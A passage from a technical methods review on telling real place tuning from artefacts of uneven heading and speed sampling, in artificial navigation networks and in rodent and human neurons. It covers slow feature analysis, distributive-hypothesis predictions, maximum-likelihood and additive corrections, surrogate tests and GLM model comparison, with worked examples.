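Three layers of slow feature analysis processed the colour images of 40 by 320 pixels, starting with patches of 10 by 10 pixels and ending with the whole view. The slow outputs varied across the entire room, so a final step recombined them into units that were each active over as small a range as possible. Franzius and colleagues trained the lower two layers once and retrained only the top layer and the final step for each movement pattern, so the early visual processing was identical throughout.

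They described most of the patterns by relative turning speed, the rate of turning in full circles divided by the rate of movement in room lengths.

| Movement during training | Relative turning speed | Resulting units |
|---|---|---|
| Open room, heading independent of movement, fast turns | 32 | Place, at any heading |
| Open room, heading independent of movement, slow turns | 0.08 | Heading, at any place |
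| Open room, heading within 90° of movement | 0.6 | Place, mostly at any heading |
| Open room, gaze on a slowly moving spot on the wall | Not independent | View of one spot, from any place |
| Linear track, few turns midway | 26 | Mostly one place and one direction |

As the rat moves, an output's rate of change is a sum of terms for position and heading. Each term is how steeply the output depends on that variable multiplied by how fast the variable is changing. An output therefore has to be insensitive to quickly changing variables if it is to be slow.

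For a rectangular room with uniform, independent movement, the mathematics gives an exact answer. The best outputs are waves, with l half-waves along the room's longer side, m along its shorter side and n full waves around the circle of headings. The value of Δ for each is proportional to

l² + (Lₓ / Lᵧ)² m² + 4v² n²

where Lₓ and Lᵧ are the lengths of the longer and shorter sides, and v is the relative turning speed. At v = 32, one wave around the circle of headings contributes 4,096, as much as 64 half-waves along the room. The slowest outputs therefore depend only on position. At v = 0.08, one heading wave contributes about 0.026, and even six waves around the circle (0.92) are slower than a single half-wave along the room (1). The slowest outputs then depend only on heading.

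The view units arise in the same way. When the rat keeps its eyes on one spot while moving, its position and heading change quickly, but the spot's location changes slowly. The spot's location takes the place of heading in the calculation.

The tuning a network develops depends on the movement during the steps from which it learns. Franzius and colleagues obtained both place units and heading units from one set of movements by reducing the learning rate during fast turns for the heading units. In *Vision-Based Robot Navigation through Combining Unsupervised Learning and Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to a robot, restricting learning to separate phases of its exploration to produce each type deliberately. The theory also predicts finer spatial detail where the rat moves slowly, and hence smaller place fields near the walls.

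Franzius and colleagues mapped their units across positions and headings, so uneven test trajectories can't explain the differences in the table. Balanced testing reveals correlations that a network learned in training, but it can't remove them. A unit that responds to one place and one direction on the linear track will still do so however evenly the experimenter samples the headings. This doesn't show that the architecture or the task requires directional fields. Testing that would require training new networks on different paths.

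Movement statistics may matter less in networks that receive signals about their own motion. In *The Role of Idiothetic Signals, Landmarks, and Conjunctive Representations*, St. Clere Smithe and Stringer (2021) gave the same kind of visual input to two versions of a self-organising network. The version that also received the speed of head rotation developed heading units, and the version that received velocity across the floor developed place units. In their account, the type of motion signal determines which units develop, provided that place units have nearby landmarks and heading units have distant ones. The two accounts are compatible, since the slow-feature network received no motion signals and only its images could shape it. But Franzius and colleagues' turning speeds should not be taken as thresholds for recurrent networks in general.

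### Recent networks trained on different paths

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended the question to networks that predict what comes next. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, a recurrent network learns to predict its next location and reward in a branching maze with 127 nodes. The experimenters kept the maze, architecture and learning objective the same and varied only the probability p that the agent would stop exploring and head for the reward.

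The more exploratory agents learned the maze's transitions more accurately, and their internal states were better organised. Along a path into or out of the maze, the states followed the order of depth more closely and took a more direct route. Similarly, when the experimenters trained the network on the recorded paths of real mice, the states were better organised for mice that spread their visits more widely. However, nobody had assigned the mice to explore more or less, so that comparison is only a correlation.

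States for inward and outward moves were more clearly separated in the exploratory agents than in the reward-driven ones. This is understandable, because the network's state predicts the result of a particular move. Varied training paths therefore do not guarantee heading-independent place fields.

The agents' states also appear to come from each agent's own navigation. If so, the agents differed in their test paths as well as their training paths. Replaying one common set of paths through all the trained networks would separate the effect of the training paths from that of the test paths.

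*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* reports that when the agent moved from an open arena to a maze of narrow corridors, the regular grids of fields broke up into separate patterns in each corridor, while place fields stayed where they were. But the network was still learning, and the maps were running averages over roughly the last 200 training updates. The grids may have broken up because of the new paths, the changing weights, or the walls' slight effect on the sensory input. Freezing the weights and replaying corridor-shaped paths in the open arena would isolate the effect of the paths.

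Later training on more varied paths may not fully remove what a network learned first. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares transformers trained on either foraging paths or shortest paths to a goal. The foraging model developed a map-like representation that generalised, while the shortest-path models relied on regularities in their routes and still required explicit directions. Further training on random walks improved generalisation in one of the shortest-path models, but an analysis of its internals suggested that its method still depended on the path. Training a new network from scratch is therefore a safer way to test whether varied experience would have produced position tuning than fine-tuning an old one.

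## Correcting activity maps for uneven heading and speed

After the data are collected, an experimenter can still calculate how much of a unit's activity map could have come from the agent's uneven headings and speeds, using only the unit's activations and the joint occupancy table. For position and heading, let the table entry T(x, h) be the number of steps the agent spent at position x with heading h.

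### Predicting the heading curve from the map, and the map from the heading curve

Neuroscientists first met this problem from the opposite side. They had place cells whose firing also seemed to depend on heading, and they wanted to know whether the heading tuning was real. Muller, Bostock and colleagues (1994), in *On the Directional Firing Properties of Hippocampal Place Cells*, considered what they called the distributive hypothesis: the cell responds only to position, and its firing differs between headings because the rat faced different ways in different places. If m(x) is the cell's map, the hypothesis predicts a heading curve, meaning a mean activity at each heading, of

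predicted c(h) = Σₓ m(x) T(x, h) / Σₓ T(x, h)

The predicted activity at heading h is the average of the activity map over the places where the animal had that heading. If the observed heading curve matches the prediction, there is no need to suppose that heading affects activity. This explanation, called the distributive hypothesis, accounts for the apparent heading tuning of place cells in some environments, as Gerlei, Passlack and colleagues (2020) note in *Grid cells are modulated by local head direction*. Muessig, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields in adulthood and early development*, found that uneven sampling accounted for most of the heading tuning of boundary vector cells, neurons that fire when a wall lies at a particular distance and compass direction from the animal.

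For a suspected false place field, the experimenter needs the mirror image. If c(h) is the observed heading curve, a unit that responds only to heading should have the map

predicted m(x) = Σₕ c(h) T(x, h) / Σₕ T(x, h)

The formula would apply, for example, to a cell that responds to clockwise movement around the arena, a case that *Spatial synchronization codes from coupled rate-phase neurons* raises.

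The next table shows the results of both formulas for the skewed north/south trajectories, in which the agent faces north on 90 of 100 steps at A and on 10 of 100 at B. The place unit has activation 1 at A and 0 at B, regardless of heading.

| Unit | Observed heading curve (north / south) | Predicted from the map | Observed map (A / B) | Predicted from the heading curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading unit | 1 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
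| Place unit | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.18 |
| Modulated field | 0.9 / 0.05 | 0.86 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.14 |

The heading unit's map is exactly what its heading curve predicts, so it is not evidence of position tuning. The place unit's map is sharper than heading can explain. Neither variable alone is enough to explain the modulated field.

Both predictions overstate how much the variable they start from explains. The place unit does not respond to heading, yet its heading curve predicts a map of 0.82 and 0.18, close to the real map of 1 and 0. This is because the heading curve already includes some of the effect of position. The gap shrinks as the skew grows. With 99 steps in one heading and 1 in the other, the place unit's predicted map would be 0.98 and 0.02, and a little noise would hide its difference from the real one. A close match between prediction and observation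 therefore shows only that heading could have produced the map.

### Estimating both effects at once

To avoid giving either variable too much credit, the experimenter can estimate the two effects together. Burgess, Cacucci and colleagues (2005) set out the standard method in *Characterizing Multiple Independent Behavioral Correlates of Cell Firing in Freely Moving Animals*. They assumed that the expected number of spikes at position x and heading h is

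p(x) d(h) T(x, h)

where p(x) is the effect of position and d(h) the effect of heading. For a network unit, the spike count becomes S(x, h), the unit's activation summed over all steps in that cell of the table. Starting with d(h) = 1 for every heading, the experimenter updates the two effects in turn:

p(x) = Σₕ S(x, h) / Σₕ d(h) T(x, h)

d(h) = Σₓ S(x, h) / Σₓ p(x) T(x, h)

In the first round, p(x) is the ordinary activity map. The denominator of d(h) then contains the activation expected from the map at each heading, so d(h) is above 1 at headings where the unit is more active than expected. The next p(x) takes d(h) into account. For the heading unit, the summed activations at A are 90 for north and 0 for south, and at B they are 10 for north and 0 for south.

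| Round | p(A) | p(B) | d(north) | d(south) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0 |

In round 1, d(north) is 100 / (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10), or 1.22. In round 2, p(A) is 90 / (1.22 × 90) and p(B) is 10 / (1.22 × 10), both 0.82. The false field is gone, and further rounds change nothing. The value 0.82 is arbitrary, because doubling every p and halving every d would give the same predictions. Multiplying p by the average of d over the two headings gives 0.5 in both places, the same value as on balanced trajectories.

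The example converges quickly because the unit is silent when the agent faces south. If its activation were 1 facing north and 0.5 facing south, the first map would have values of 0.95 and 0.55 at the two places, and these would not come within 1% of each other until the tenth round. On the nearly tied trajectories, this would take more than 90 rounds. An experimenter who stops after a fixed number of rounds could therefore report a false field that was still shrinking, so it is safer to stop only when the values no longer change.

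When position and heading are perfectly tied along the trajectories, the procedure stops immediately, but its result depends on the starting point. Starting with a flat heading curve attributes all the tuning to position, while starting with a flat map attributes it all to heading. Running the procedure from both starting points takes little compute and can reveal this dependence.

The method is a maximum-likelihood one because, for spike counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the final p and d make the observed counts as probable as possible. Activations are not counts, so this justification doesn't apply to them. But if a unit's activation is never negative, the model still reproduces its total activation in each place and its total activation at each heading.

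In *Directional Tuning of Phase Precession Properties in the Hippocampus*, Yiu, Leutgeb and Leibold (2022) applied the method to place fields from eight rats that foraged in square and nearly circular enclosures. After the correction, 146 of 800 fields in the hippocampal subregion CA1 (18%) were significantly directional, as were 111 of 521 in CA2 (21%) and 45 of 396 in CA3 (11%), compared with about 5% expected by chance. Most fields had no detectable heading preference, but the correction did not remove all directionality.

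Yiu and colleagues also found that directionality in CA1 and CA2 was stronger in fields that touched a wall. Walls are conspicuous landmarks, which could make a cell truly directional, but they also restrict the headings an animal can have. The correction reduces this sampling bias but cannot supply data for headings that never occurred at a wall. Fields with few spikes also had inflated directionality scores, so they analysed only fields with more than 40 spikes. For a network unit, the equivalent would be a minimum number of separate visits to the field.

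The model's central assumption is that the effects of position and heading multiply. Heading can therefore scale a unit's whole map up or down but cannot change the map's shape, so the model misdescribes a unit that prefers north in one place and south in another.

### Activations that can be negative

The multiplicative method breaks down for units whose activations fall on both sides of zero. Adding a constant makes the numbers positive, but two effects that multiply before the shift will generally not multiply after it. A better choice for such units is to assume that the effects add, so that the expected activation is p(x) + d(h). The updates become

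p(x) = observed map at x − average of d(h) over the steps at x

d(h) = observed heading curve at h − average of p(x) over the steps with heading h

Suppose a unit has activation 1 when the agent faces north and −1 when it faces south. On the skewed trajectories, its first map is 0.8 at A and −0.8 at B. The first estimate of the heading effect is 0.36 for north and −0.36 for south, and subtracting it reduces the map to 0.51 at A and −0.51 at B. Each further round multiplies the map by 0.64, shrinking it towards zero, with values of about ±0.014 by the tenth round. A linear regression with one indicator variable for each position bin and each heading gives the final result in one step.

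The second update subtracts the distributive prediction, so subtracting that prediction from the observed heading curve just once is the same as stopping after the first round. In the example, this leaves a heading effect of 0.36 when the true effect is 1. The shortfall depends on the skew. If the agent had faced north on 60 out of 100 steps at A and 40 out of 100 at B, the single subtraction would leave 0.96.

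The choice between the additive and multiplicative models depends on the layer. The multiplicative model is a reasonable first choice for units whose output is never negative, and the additive model suits units whose output ranges from −1 to 1. If the network's code exposes a unit's weighted sum before the nonlinearity, the additive model may describe that sum better than the output. When the choice is unclear, the experimenter can fit both models. If a field remains after only one of the two corrections, the separate maps for each heading need a closer look.

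### Matching and stratifying by speed

Speed could replace heading in any of these formulas once the experimenter divides it into bins. But two simpler methods work without assuming that effects add or multiply. In stratifying, the experimenter makes a separate map for each speed range, then averages the maps using the same weights in every place. In matching, the experimenter randomly discards steps until each speed range has the same number of steps in every place.

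For example, a unit's activation might equal the agent's speed, and the agent might move twice as fast on average in the centre of a room as at the walls.

| Region | Steps at speed 1 | Steps at speed 3 | Mean speed | Ordinary map | Stratified map | Matched map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 90 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Centre | 30 | 70 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The ordinary map shows a field in the centre. The map of slow steps alone reads 1 in both regions, and the map of fast steps reads 3 in both, so their average is flat. Matching keeps 30 slow steps and 10 fast steps from each region and also gives a flat map. (The two flat maps differ in height because they weight slow and fast steps differently.)

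Matching discards 120 of the 200 steps. The map also varies slightly with the random selection, so it is best to repeat the selection many times and average the maps. Stratifying keeps every step, but half the value for the walls comes from only ten fast steps. Neither method works if the agent is never fast at the walls or never slow in the centre.

The speed ranges must also be narrow. Suppose one range covers all speeds below 2, and within it the agent averages 0.8 at the walls and 1.6 in the centre. A unit whose activity is proportional to speed will still be twice as active in the centre on the "slow" map. The experimenter can check for this by comparing mean speed between places within each range. In a recurrent network, a unit may also respond to the agent's speed several steps earlier. The experimenter would then need to match average speed over a short window instead of speed at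 the current step.

Many animal studies apply a crude form of stratification by dropping slow periods. Yiu and colleagues, for example, excluded periods when the rat moved slower than 5 centimetres per second. This removes pauses, when a neuron may behave quite differently, but leaves all the variation in speed above the cutoff. Steps in which an artificial agent collides or waits should be excluded in the same way.

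Matching is also useful for comparing groups. Young rats in the study by Muessig and colleagues moved at different speeds from adults and covered different distances, which might have explained why their boundary cells had less precise maps. The maps were still less precise than those of adults when the experimenters subsampled the data to match either speed or distance. The same problem arises in comparing a network early and late in training if each version controls its own movement, because a better-trained agent will often move faster and pause less.

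Matching on both heading and speed is possible but discards a lot of data. On the skewed trajectories, matching headings alone would keep only 10 steps from each combination of place and heading, or 40 out of 200. Splitting those steps further by speed would leave some combinations with almost no steps.

### Surrogates and their null hypotheses

A corrected map is rarely perfectly flat, so the experimenter has to judge whether the remaining variation is more than chance would produce. Experimenters usually do this by making surrogates, which are copies of the data altered to remove one relationship, and checking how often they score as high as the real data. The test accounts only for explanations based on the relationships that the surrogates preserve.

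| Surrogate | Preserves | Removes | Explanation that a high real score rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular shift of the activations | The unit's fluctuations over time; the agent's path | Every link between activation and behaviour | Chance alignment of two slowly changing series |
| Resampling by position | The activity map; the agent's path | Effects of heading beyond those of position | Heading tuning produced by uneven sampling of positions |
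| Resampling by heading | The heading curve; the agent's path | Effects of position beyond those of heading | A place field produced by uneven sampling of headings |

In a circular shift, the experimenter slides the series of activations along the path by a random number of steps, and the values that run off the end re-enter at the beginning. The shift should be longer than the time over which the unit's activation stays similar, and should stay within one episode so that no activations cross a reset. If an agent runs laps of equal length, a shift of one lap lines the activations up with the same positions, which makes the test too strict.

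The north-facing unit, with 0.53 bits of spatial information, would wrongly pass a circular-shift test for position tuning. Resampling by heading avoids this error. The experimenter shuffles the activations among the north-facing steps, and separately among the south-facing steps, then recomputes the map. The shuffle has no effect on the north-facing unit's map because every north-facing step has the same activation, so the surrogates also score 0.53 bits and the field is not significant. A pure place unit scores 1 bit, while its surrogates score about 0.32. To control for speed as well as heading, the experimenter can shuffle only among steps that share both a heading and a speed range.

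Shuffling single steps destroys the smoothness of the activations over time, so the surrogates vary too little and too many units appear significant. Exchanging whole runs of north-facing steps between visits or episodes largely avoids this problem.

Yiu and colleagues combined a maximum-likelihood correction for uneven sampling with a shift test for chance. For each place field, they joined all the stretches of path that crossed it and shifted the spikes circularly along the joined path 200 times. They called the field directional if its corrected heading curve was more lopsided than 95% of the curves from the shifted spikes. The shift breaks the spikes' link to position within the field as well as to heading, so the method relies on the correction alone to deal with uneven sampling.

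Another variant shifts only one explanatory variable, which preserves the relationship between the neurons' activity and the other variables. Shifting the activity itself would destroy that relationship. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* predicted the activity of neurons from position, speed and goal location, then shifted each variable in turn and measured how much worse the prediction became. Shifting position worsened the prediction most.

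It helps to run these tests on simulated units with known tuning before relying on them. Muessig and colleagues did this to check the finding that boundary cells in a square box mostly preferred the directions of the four walls. They simulated cells with evenly spread preferences, generated spikes along the rats' real paths, and found no clustering around those directions. When they gave the simulated cells the preferences measured in the real cells, the clustering appeared. In a network study, the experimenter can simulate units that respond only to heading or only to speed along the recorded paths, add realistic noise, and count how many the tests classify as place units.

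### Heading effects that survive in grid cells

Gerlei and colleagues applied resampling by position to grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that have many firing fields arranged in a triangular lattice. Researchers had assumed that "pure" grid cells respond to position alone, unlike conjunctive grid cells, which fire only at one heading. The data came from 34 pure grid cells in mice and 68 in rats, recorded in open arenas.

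A standard test compared the headings at which each cell fired with the headings over the whole session, and the two differed significantly in all 102 cells. Uneven sampling could have caused this, so Gerlei and colleagues made surrogate data by reassigning each cell's spikes to points on the animal's path, with probabilities taken from the cell's activity map. They divided heading into 20 bins and counted those in which the real firing rate differed from the surrogates. The average was 7.3 bins per cell in mice and 4.1 in rats. All 34 mouse cells and 56 of the 68 rat cells had more such bins than expected from the surrogates. Uneven sampling might therefore explain the standard test's result in the other 12 rat cells, although the rat recordings were also shorter (about 12 minutes, against 25 for the mice), which made a real effect harder to detect.

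Speed was unlikely to explain the heading effect. Most of the cells had speed scores below 0.1, the threshold earlier studies used to identify speed cells, and the strength of the effect was unrelated to a cell's speed score.

The same analysis of single fields found heading effects in 38 of 44 fields in mice and 47 of 83 in rats. Fields of the same cell often preferred different headings. The median correlation between their heading curves was 0.02 in mice and 0.12 in rats, compared with 0.82 and 0.72 for conjunctive cells. Many curves also had several peaks. A score designed for a single preferred heading tends to miss these because peaks in opposite directions cancel out. For network units with more than one field, it therefore makes sense to correct each field separately and compare whole heading curves, not only their average directions.

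These counts may be somewhat too high. Reassigning spikes one at a time removes bursts and differences between passes, so the surrogates may vary less than a real position-only cell would. Comparing the two halves of each session is a more cautious test. In mice, the heading curves of 16 of 34 cells, but only 8 of 44 fields, were more consistent between halves than those of 95% of the surrogates. Gerlei and colleagues ran the same comparison on simulated grid cells that did have heading effects, and only 12 of 19 cells and 29 of 106 fields passed. Low consistency is therefore expected with so little data, even if the effects are real. The evidence for heading effects is strong for the population but weaker for any particular field.

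### Reading raw scores in thalamic place cells

Scores for position and heading are hard to interpret separately, as a study of the thalamus shows. In *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus*, Lomi, Jeffery and Mitchell (2023) recorded 733 neurons from six rats foraging in a square box and classified 61 of them (8%) as place cells, which nobody had reported in that nucleus before. Theta, in the title, is a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. The table gives average information scores in bits per spike.

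| Cell type | Number of cells | Heading information | Spatial information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading cells without theta rhythm | 122 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Heading cells with theta rhythm | 158 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Place cells | 61 | 0.40 | 1.37 |

The place cells had more heading information than one of the two groups of heading cells. Uneven headings inside the fields could explain this, as with the place cell that Skaggs and colleagues analysed. The fields covered only about 9% of the box on average, which makes this explanation more plausible. The 0.40 bits should be compared with the score of the curve that the distributive hypothesis predicts for the same cells.

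Lomi and colleagues also compared the scores with those of 55 place cells from the hippocampus, which averaged 0.29 bits of heading information. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), which shows at most that the two groups were about equally directional. This is weak support for Lomi and colleagues' view that the thalamic cells were purely spatial, because Yiu and colleagues found that a minority of hippocampal fields remain directional after correction. The thalamic fields also stayed in the same places in darkness, which is better evidence that they were real. Maps from light and dark trials had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for two trials in the light.

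Running speed affected 50 of the 61 thalamic place cells (82%) and a similar share of the hippocampal ones (73%). To find out whether speed produced any of the fields, the experimenter would have to compare maps at matched speeds.

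## Comparing regression models with and without position

Correcting a map for heading or speed handles one or two confounds at a time, and the corrected map does not show how much of a unit's activation is explained by position. A generalised linear model (GLM) can include every logged variable at once. The experimenter fits the model with and without position, then compares how well each version predicts the unit's activation in held-out episodes. If including position does not improve the predictions, the comparison provides no evidence that the unit is tuned to position.

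### Building the model

A GLM adds up one contribution from each variable. For a unit that might depend on position x, heading h, speed s and step number k, the sum at time t is

η(t) = b + P[x(t)] + H[h(t)] + S[s(t)] + K[k(t)]

where b is a constant and P is a list with one weight for each position bin. At each step, only the weight for the agent's current bin enters the sum. H, S and K work in the same way. A fixed function f then turns the sum into the expected activation, f(η(t)). Statisticians usually name the inverse of f, the link function, so a model with an exponential f has a "log link", and a model that uses the sum unchanged has an "identity link".

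Binning a variable allows a response of any shape but needs many weights. A smooth term, such as a spline (a curve joined from short polynomial pieces), needs fewer weights but can't follow sharp changes. Position usually needs bins or a fine two-dimensional spline, because a unit may have more than one place field, and each can be anywhere.

For neurons, f is usually exponential, and the spike count in each short time bin is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that maximise

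Σₜ [n(t) log λ(t) − λ(t)]

where n(t) is the number of spikes in time bin t and λ(t) is the expected number. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the effects of the variables multiply. The maximum-likelihood correction for uneven headings, which estimates p(x) and d(h) in turn, fits this same model with only two terms.

Activations are not counts, so the experimenter has to choose another link function and error distribution. The simplest choice is an identity link with Gaussian errors. Fitting this model minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual activation. With bins for position and heading, it gives the same result as the additive correction and suits the same units.

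It suits rectified units less well because they output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, which may be on most steps. One option is to keep the Poisson formula, which also works for fractional values as long as none is negative. Another is to model the weighted input before rectification, as with the additive correction. A third is to fit one regression for whether the unit is active and another for the size of its output when it is active.

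A model with hundreds of weights will fit accidents of the data unless something restrains it. Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, subtracted a penalty for differences between neighbouring bins,

(β / 2) Σⱼ (wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁)²

where wⱼ is the weight of bin j and a larger β forces a smoother response. For position, the penalty applies along both the rows and the columns of the grid. Bins with few steps borrow from their neighbours, which reduces noise but also means that the weight of a rarely visited bin may be mostly a guess. The experimenter should choose β using episodes that take no part in the final test, and choose it separately for each variable. If the penalty on heading is too strong, for example, position may pick up effects that belong to heading.

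### Scoring on held-out episodes

Adding a variable never makes an unpenalised model fit its own training data worse, so the comparison has to use other data. For a Gaussian model, the usual score is the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − Σₜ [y(t) − ŷ(t)]² / Σₜ [y(t) − ȳ]²

where y(t) is the activation on a held-out step, ŷ(t) is the prediction and ȳ is the mean activation in the training episodes. The score is negative if the model predicts worse than that mean.

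For spikes, the usual score is the gain in log-likelihood over a model that always predicts the mean rate, divided by the number of spikes. If the model contains only position bins, has no penalty and is scored on its own training data, this gain in bits per spike equals the spatial information of the activity map. The GLM therefore extends the spatial information score to several variables and adds a test on new data.

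In the skewed trajectories introduced earlier, the agent faces north on 90 of 100 steps at A and 10 of 100 at B. A regression model of the north-facing unit scores 0.53 bits with position alone, 1 bit with heading alone and 1 bit with both. Removing position from the full model leaves the score unchanged, while removing heading lowers it by 0.47 bits.

With 50 episodes, the experimenter might form ten groups of five, hold out each group in turn, and fit every model to the other 45. This gives ten paired differences between the model with position and the one without. A signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to be positive, can give a p-value, but only an approximate one because the training sets overlap. With only four groups, even an improvement in every group can't reach the usual 5% level, because the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16.

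The held-out episodes must also take place in the same room as the training episodes. The units that Kanitscheider and Fiete recorded had different fields in different rooms, so position weights from one room would predict badly in another, even for units with a clear field in each. In an environment such as ForageWorld, which generates a new layout every episode, the experimenter would need to fix one layout and run many episodes in it.

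### Hardcastle's model selection

Hardcastle and colleagues applied this method to 794 neurons from the medial entorhinal cortex of 14 mice, which foraged for scattered food in square boxes. Earlier studies of this region had mostly classified neurons by the shape of their responses, such as how closely a map resembled a regular grid, and so missed neurons with irregular responses. The GLM tests only whether a variable helps to predict the spikes.

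The four variables were position, heading, running speed and the phase of the theta rhythm. Including or excluding each one gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 models with at least one variable. Hardcastle and colleagues fitted all 15 to each neuron's activity in 20-millisecond bins and scored them with ten-fold cross-validation.

Each neuron's model was chosen by forward selection. The search started with the best one-variable model and compared it with the best two-variable model containing that variable. If the larger model predicted held-out spikes significantly better (p < 0.05, one-sided signed-rank test), the search moved on to three variables, and so on. Otherwise it stopped. A neuron remained unclassified if its final model did not significantly outperform a constant firing rate.

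| Variable | Bins | Neurons whose selected model includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 400 | 421 (53%) |
| Heading | 18 | 254 (32%) |
| Speed | 10 | 242 (30%) |
| Theta phase | 18 | 464 (58%) |

In total, 617 neurons (77%) depended on at least one variable, and 561 (71%) depended on position, heading or speed. The shape scores classified only 332 (42%). The gap was wider for mixed selectivity, with 292 neurons (37%) depending on two or more of position, heading and speed but only 54 (7%) passing two or more shape thresholds. Of the 421 neurons whose model included position, 307 counted as neither grid cells nor border cells, which fire along the edges of the environment.

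A position term in the selected model does not establish position tuning in the strict sense. The boxes had a white cue on one wall, and the models had no term for what the mouse could see or for its distance from the walls. A neuron that responded to the cue or to a wall would therefore have counted as a position neuron. Still, position in the study improved prediction beyond what heading, speed and theta phase could provide, which is much stronger evidence of position tuning than a place field in an activity map.

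The procedure is still in use. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) fits the same kind of model to neurons recorded in people and adds a variable only if the larger model significantly outperforms the best model from the previous step.

### Unique and shared contributions

The experimenter can start with the full model and remove one variable, rather than adding variables one at a time. The variable's unique contribution is how much worse the model then predicts held-out data. Suppose position alone explains 0.42 of the variance in a unit's activation, heading alone explains 0.38, and both together explain 0.45. Position's unique contribution is then 0.07, and heading's is 0.03.

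| Part of the explained variance | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to position | 0.45 − 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Unique to heading | 0.45 − 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Shared | 0.42 + 0.38 − 0.45 | 0.35 |

Either variable can account for the shared 0.35, so we can't tell from the comparison which one it belongs to. Position's real share could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.42. Averaging position's gain when it enters first (0.42) and second (0.07) gives 0.245, but splitting the shared part equally is only a convention.

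The size of the shared part depends on both the unit and the trajectories. The next table gives the results for a noiseless place unit, whose activation is 1 at A and 0 at B, on the four sets of trajectories used earlier.

| Trajectories | Position alone | Heading alone | Both | Unique to position | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Skewed | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
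| Nearly tied | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Tied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row describes the same unit, but position's unique contribution falls from 1 to 0. In this simple case, this contribution is the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor. A small unique contribution is therefore weak evidence against position tuning when position and heading overlap heavily, and unique contributions from different sets of trajectories are not comparable.

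A clear sign of the collinearity described earlier is therefore that the full model predicts well, but removing either variable barely worsens its predictions. *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* describes the extreme case for events in time, noting that if two events always occur the same interval apart, no regression can separate the responses to them.

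The shared part can also be negative. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 higher at A than at B, and 1 lower when the agent faces north than when it faces south. On the skewed trajectories, the two effects nearly cancel because the agent mostly faces north at A. Position and heading each explain 0.1 of the variance alone, but together they explain all of it. Each therefore has a unique contribution of 0.9, and the shared part is −0.8. The activity map is almost flat even though position has a large effect, so an analysis that tests only units with a place field would miss this one.

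Forward selection looks for the smallest set of variables that predicts as well as any larger set, within the limits of the significance test. In the example with scores of 0.42 and 0.38, it would choose position first. With few episodes, the extra 0.03 from heading might not be significant, and the unit would count as a pure position unit. If heading had scored slightly higher alone, the same unit might have counted as a pure heading unit. Dropping variables treats position and heading alike and shows the uncertainty as two small unique contributions and a large shared part.

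Hardcastle and colleagues used both methods. After selecting a model for each neuron, they measured each variable's contribution by removing it from the model. For a neuron whose model included position and heading, position's contribution was the full model's score minus the score of the heading-only model. Among neurons with mixed selectivity, position usually contributed the most, but the variables' relative contributions varied continuously between neurons, with no clear division into types. Dropping position from the full model is the better way to test whether a place field is false, because it credits position only with what the confounds cannot explain.

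### Variables missing from the model

A regression can only allow for the variables it contains. If a variable affects a unit and the model omits it, correlated variables in the model take over part of its effect. Stevenson (2018), in *Omitted Variable Bias in GLMs of Neural Spiking Activity*, sets out the size of this bias for linear regression:

estimated effect = true effect + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀXₕ βₕ

Here X contains the included variables, Xₕ the omitted ones, and βₕ the omitted variables' effects on the neuron. The matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀXₕ contains the coefficients from regressing the omitted variables on the included ones. The bias is therefore zero if the omitted variables have no effect or if the included ones do not predict them.

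For the north-facing unit, the true effect of position is 0 and the effect of heading is 1. On the skewed trajectories, the share of north-facing steps is 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B, a difference of 0.8. A regression that omits heading will therefore estimate a position effect of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. This equals the difference between the two places on the unit's activity map, because an ordinary activity map is itself a regression on position that omits every other variable.

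With a log link, omitting a variable can bias the position map even if that variable is uncorrelated with position. For instance, speed might have the same average everywhere but vary more in the centre of the room. A unit whose activation rises exponentially with speed would then be more active on average in the centre, because the fastest steps there raise the mean more than the slowest steps lower it. Stevenson warns that bias can occur even in a properly randomised experiment. If position and the omitted variable are independent, however, a log-link model's map is too high or too low by the same factor everywhere, so its shape is still correct.

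Stevenson measured the effect in 68 place cells from a rat foraging in an open area. The rat's average speed inside a cell's place field ranged from 80% to 135% of its overall average, and its headings were more variable in some fields than in others. Adding speed and heading to a position-only model reduced the variation in the cells' maps by 9% on average and by 27% in one example, but the fields stayed in the same places. Omitting these variables had exaggerated the cells' position tuning but had not created it. However, Stevenson had selected cells that already looked like place cells, and all of them came from one recording.

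An average can hide large biases in individual cells. In an analysis of 81 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, Stevenson added reaching speed to a model of how each neuron's firing depended on reach direction. The neurons' preferred directions barely shifted on average, but the individual shifts had a standard deviation of 32°. In a network study, the change in each unit's position term is therefore worth reporting along with the average change.

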